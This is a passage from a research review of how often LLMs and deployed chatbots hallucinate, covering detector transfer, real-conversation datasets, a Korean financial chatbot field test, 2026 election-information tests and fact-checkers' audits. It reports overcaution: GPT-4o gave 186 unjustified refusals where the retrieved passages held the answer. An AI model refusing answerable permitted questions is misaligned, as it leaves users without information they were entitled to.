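Detectors didn't transfer well even between *RAGTruth*'s own tasks. One trained on question answering had an AUROC of 0.51 on business descriptions and 0.53 on summaries.

Dubanowska and colleagues found that the mix of tasks is a likely reason. Annotators marked errors in 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions and in about half of its other answers. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, which measures the model's use of the passage and of its memory, has an AUROC of 0.73. A detector can do well on the whole dataset by recognising the format of the business records, but this doesn't help it on SQuAD.

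These results concern detectors that use a model's internal states, so they may not apply to LettuceDetect, which uses only text. They still make it hard to conclude much from a failed transfer, because a detector that is trained on one passage-based question set and fails on another would probably also fail on PsiloQA, whatever caused the errors there.

### The detector sees a passage either way

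The models that answered PsiloQA's questions were given no source, but the detectors Rykov and colleagues trained receive the Wikipedia passage along with the question and answer, just as LettuceDetect receives the retrieved passages. When a model writes that Lillian Richter was born in 1932, the detector can compare that with the passage, which gives 1915. The comparison is the same whether the model misread the passage or never saw it.

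Both kinds of training therefore teach a detector to compare an answer with a text. Successful transfer would show that this skill is general, but not that the errors have the same cause. GPT-5-mini's results also suggest that the skill is general. It scored similarly on the two datasets, at 0.642 and 0.603, without special training on either, though it still marks too much in correct *RAGTruth* answers.

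Access to the passage also seems to matter more than the kind of error. On English PsiloQA, the uncertainty measures had an AP of 59–64%, compared with 82–85% for the detectors that Rykov and colleagues trained on its passages. There is a similar gap in *RAGTruth*, where *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports an AUROC of about 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.76 for RAGAS on answers from Llama 2 13B. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers from a model and looks for disagreement between them, while RAGAS checks the answer against the retrieved text.

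When a product answers from memory, its detector has no source passage to check the answer against, so the system must search for one. Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani tested detection with evidence from Google in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. They report that outside evidence generally improved detection, but that the results depended heavily on the quality of the search. PsiloQA's detectors don't depend on a search because they receive the passage from which GPT-4o wrote the question. They therefore probably score higher on PsiloQA than they would in a product that had to search for its own evidence.

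## Errors recorded in real conversations and deployed products

Researchers wrote or selected the questions behind almost all the errors discussed so far. Chat logs and tests of finished products are closer to what users encounter, though neither is a representative sample of ordinary use. Public logs are usually years older than the models people now use, and product testers choose what to ask.

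### Conversations from 2023

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) present AuthenHallu in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. To their knowledge, it is the first hallucination detection dataset made entirely from real conversations. The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. The models had no retrieval, so their factual errors are no-context errors that arose in real use.

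Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers. They dropped conversations with redacted names, unsafe content, or very short or very long questions, which left about 48,000. They then sorted the questions by topic and removed topics that were mainly stories or code, because such answers are hard to judge objectively. They took 400 of the remaining 25,600 conversations, picking the most typical ones from each topic. The sample therefore leaves out programming, long conversations and unusual questions.

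Annotators found an error in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%.

| What the answer conflicts with | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The model says that an object falling from 100 metres lands with a different energy from the energy an object gains when lifted to 100 metres | 157 |
| The user's request | The user asks how to make amphetamines and the model explains what amphetamine is | 85 |
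| The conversation or the answer itself | The algebra in an answer about the price of a bat and a ball is inconsistent | 9 |

The amphetamine example stretches the meaning of "hallucination", because nothing in the quoted reply is obviously false and the model may have been avoiding a dangerous request. If only conflicts with facts count as hallucinations, the rate falls to 19.6%.

Questions about mathematics and about dates and times had the highest error rates, at 60% each, followed by questions about AI models at 42%. With 24 topics, each has only about 33 answers on average, so these percentages could easily be off by 15 points. Still, calculation errors seem to have been common in real chats, and PsiloQA's design mostly excludes them.

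Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations independently and reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.591, compared with 0.81 for Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators on answers to benchmark questions. Real chats are more open-ended, so it is often less clear what a correct answer would be. One annotator alone labelled the other 200 conversations, half of the dataset.

Ren and colleagues then asked six open models to spot the errors from the question and answer alone. Qwen3-32B did best, with an F1 of 0.64. Mistral-7B scored 0.38, below the 0.48 that a detector would get by flagging every answer. Ren and colleagues conclude that such detectors aren't reliable enough for real use. That conclusion is fair, but the annotators' average F1 against one another was only 0.74, so even a perfect detector could hardly have scored near 1 on these labels.

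The 31.4% rate can't be used to estimate the rate for chatbots in late 2026, because they are much better at arithmetic than the models of 2023 and many of them search the web. The mix of errors has probably changed too, since better arithmetic doesn't help a model recall obscure names.

### Real questions with new answers

Two benchmarks from 2024 took material from real chats but collected new answers. WildHallucinations tests models on people, places and other entities from users' conversations. About half of these have no Wikipedia page, so question sets drawn only from Wikipedia, such as PreciseWikiQA, leave out many of the things people ask about.

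Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, started from about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT and looked for questions likely to cause errors. They searched for replies with phrases such as "As an AI language model", which often mark a question the model struggles with, and trained a classifier to find similar cases. They then kept only questions on which Alpaca, a weak model from 2023, hallucinated. The finished set has 500 questions, with 100 of each of five types:

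- requests for information the model can't have, such as live news
- hard reasoning problems
- requests for inappropriate content
- requests involving images, sound or video
- confused questions or questions with false premises

GPT-4-Turbo hallucinated on 19% of the questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo on 35% and Alpaca on 99%. All three rates depend on how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions, and Alpaca's follows from that choice. The researchers acknowledge that the set may not reflect everyday use. The questions are real, but selecting them this way has the same effect as the difficulty filters in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

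The types of question are more informative than the rates. Only some of them test whether a model can recall a fact. For example, a text-only model asked to describe a video may invent a description, and no amount of parametric knowledge would prevent that.

Zhu and colleagues also had experts compare GPT-4's answers with and without search results on 20 of the questions. With search, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 20% to 5%, or from four answers to one. So few answers are weak evidence of how much search helped.

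### Planted errors and errors from a live financial chatbot

Unlike AuthenHallu and HaluEval-Wild, *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports errors from a product that retrieves documents. These errors come from a field test of a deployed financial chatbot that used RAG. Cho, Lee and colleagues also built a detection dataset about Korean finance by having GPT-4o write correct conversations based on official documents and then planting errors in them. They sort both sets of errors into the same five types.

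In the field test, human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for some kind of fault, which could also be an outdated document or a badly handled attempt to manipulate the chatbot. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Cho and colleagues extrapolate from this to the whole test:

Hallucination rate ≈ 960 × (224 / 434) / 2,265 ≈ 21.9% of all answers

This assumes that the inspected answers are typical of the flagged ones and that the assessors didn't miss any hallucinations in the answers they passed.

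The table compares these errors with the planted ones. It also includes results from an experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dataset's questions freely and a third model judged the answers.

| Type of error | Planted (404) | Two models answering freely (282) | Field test (224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passages or the conversation | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Adds something the passages don't support | 19% | 5% | 37% |
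| Doesn't answer the question asked | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| Refuses although the passages contain the answer | 13% | 67% | 5% |
| Answers although the passages lack the answer | 10% | 21% | 29% |

In two thirds of the field-test errors, the chatbot either added something unsupported or answered without any evidence in the passages. These two types make up only 29% of the planted errors. They are the types most like no-context errors, because their content has to come from outside the passages. Invented details were the largest group in the field test, with 73 cases, compared with 22 wrong numbers. The field test and the many baseless additions in *RAGTruth* both suggest that many errors in RAG products come from the model's memory. But the field test covers only one product, and some of the added details may have been true.

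The mix of errors varied considerably among the freely answering models. GPT-4o produced 186 of the 189 unjustified refusals, while Gemini's most common error was to answer without evidence. Cho and colleagues describe their dataset as a controlled stress test and don't claim it reproduces the errors of any one service.

The dataset's wrong mix of error types seems to matter little for testing strong detectors. In a test where GPT-5 had to name the type of error, it recognised 82% of the planted errors as errors of some kind. Weighting its results by the field test's mix also gives 82%, because GPT-5 was better than average at one of the two underrepresented types and worse at the other.

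A more serious problem is that planted errors of a given type may not look like real ones. Cho and colleagues planted answers without evidence by keeping a correct answer and replacing the passages with others that don't support it, so the answer is unfaithful to the passages but still true. A chatbot that answers a customer without evidence may well get the facts wrong, and that error may be easier or harder to notice than a planted one. Checking this would require the original conversations, which Cho and colleagues can't release because they are proprietary.

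### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a test of the voting information that AI products give. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the test covered 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The answers had 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each, so most of them probably drew on web pages.

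Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises results reported by the broadcaster NPR. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

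Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. The objection is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic's election safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information. Users of a developer interface also usually decide whether the model can search, and the average of ten citations doesn't show that Claude searched for every answer. But if the web version did about as badly,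 the interface can't explain most of the errors.

The same argument arose over earlier models in 2024, when researchers writing in the Las Vegas Sun reported that experts had rated half of the models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. These researchers had also used developer interfaces. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service called "Vote by Text" for Californians, and Meta replied that the public wouldn't use Llama 2 for such questions. An invented service is a typical no-context error. A deadline that is a few weeks off could come from an old web page, the model's memory or a misreading, and the label "outdated" doesn't distinguish between these causes.

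Other tests from 2026 produced higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. These results can't be combined into a trend because the researchers counted different faults.

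Elections are also a small part of what people ask about. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, based on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share rose to more than 5% on Election Day. IFPG's figures therefore matter a great deal to voters in one week of the year but are a poor estimate of how often chatbots are wrong in general.

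The UK's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight UK voters had used chatbots for information around an election, and that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. An error rate of one in seven therefore doesn't mean that chatbots leave people worse informed than the alternatives would.

### Full Fact's tests of breaking claims

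In February 2026 the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims it was about to debunk. A reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Full Fact repeated the question after publishing its article.

It recorded 39 major errors in five months but doesn't give the number of questions, so there is no error rate. By a count of its published list, 32 of the 39 cases concern a picture or video, such as an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight that Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model identified as real.

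OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface and given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that can't open a post has to judge the picture from the wording of the question. Any error it makes is then much like a no-context error, even though the prompt appears to contain a source.

Google objected that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were presumably online. Full Fact had already seen Grok and Gemini correct themselves by citing those articles, so the retest is weak evidence of what a user would have seen while a claim was new.

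Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports similar failures in searches using screenshots from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the AI summaries didn't indicate the problem. Results from one interface may not hold for another, even when both come from Google. The consumer organisation Which? put the same questions to Gemini and to the AI summaries in Google Search, and found sometimes striking differences in accuracy.

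Access to the web also created errors. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. But it added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. If the articles contained that claim, it was false but supported by the retrieved sources, as in the Kestrel Bridge example, and a detector that compares answers with the retrieved pages would not have flagged it.

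Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. But models repeatedly presented outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

SimpleQA can't measure errors like these because it excludes questions whose answers change over time or depend on whether the user lives in Scotland or England. The voting test found many errors of the same kind. So the best-documented errors in 2026 products mostly concern facts that no-context question sets exclude by design.

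### Fewer refusals and more repeated falsehoods

Public data on how often assistants search the web is scarce, but *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, by the news-rating company NewsGuard, compares chatbots' answers in August 2024 and August 2025, a period when search became common. The share of questions the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated a falsehood almost doubled, to 35%. NewsGuard blames web search, saying it leads chatbots to treat unreliable sites as credible.

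If the earlier figure was about 18%, as "almost doubled" implies, the remaining shares follow.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the falsehood | about 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the falsehood | about 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of questions answered | about 26% | 35% |

Both true and false answers became more common. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly reports that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread misinformation on others. The last row shows that the answers chatbots did give also became less reliable. This could be because search found bad pages, or because the questions chatbots used to decline were the hardest. The comparison can't separate these effects because developers changed web access, refusal behavior and the models in the same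 year.

The rates don't describe ordinary use, because few users write prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard tests ten false claims with prompts of this kind, as well as with neutral prompts and prompts that assume the claim is true (Dataconomy, 2025).

Products that use search can still report their sources incorrectly. The EBU and BBC organised a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed assistants' answers about the news. Popular Information reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Of the direct quotations in the answers, 12% were inaccurate, and some were invented.

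In an older test, researchers gave eight AI search products material from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, more than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. ChatGPT Search answered all 200 questions and was completely right on 28%. A web search could in principle have found most of these articles, so the test shows that an error can still be a guess even when the product has the right tool. Newer products may do much better.

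### Whether tests without search still matter

Some argue that only tests with search matter, because people now mostly use products that can search. The companies objected to IFPG's and Full Fact's tests on similar grounds, arguing that a test should reproduce what the user sees. Some evidence supports this view. The products IFPG tested gave about ten citations per answer, and rankings based on answers from memory didn't hold with search in HalluHard and mostly didn't in FACTS. Someone choosing a chatbot for questions about voting should therefore look at tests of the finished product's answers to such questions.

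Artificial Analysis and HalluHard defend tests without search, arguing that a model can't look up every statement it makes and needs knowledge of its own to search well.

The first argument is strongest for long answers, because checking dozens of claims separately would make a product slow and expensive. In practice, the product will look up some claims and generate the rest from memory or by inference. The Korean field test is consistent with this, since unsupported additions were the most common error even though the chatbot had documents to use.

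Full Fact's results illustrate why models need background knowledge to search well and judge what they find. A model that hasn't learned that the rules on a benefit differ between England and Scotland may not search for both or ask where the user lives. It may then give a user in Scotland a wrong answer that cites a correct page about England. A model that has learned how rarely the King comments on city politics could use that knowledge to discount an article reporting that he did. Neither example shows that a higher score on a test like AA-Omniscience would prevent such errors, because that test measures recall of exact facts and these cases require broad background knowledge.

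The main disagreement is about how much of products' output still comes from the model's memory. Counting citations doesn't measure this, because an answer with ten links may also contain statements the model never looked up. Developers could measure it from their own logs by recording which statements followed a search and having people check a random sample of those that did and those that didn't.

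The relevance of a no-context score also depends on the subject. No model can recall a registration deadline that officials set after its training ended, so the product has to search and a no-context score is almost irrelevant. For a basic physics question, like the one about the falling object in AuthenHallu, a product may never search, in which case users encounter its error rate without search.
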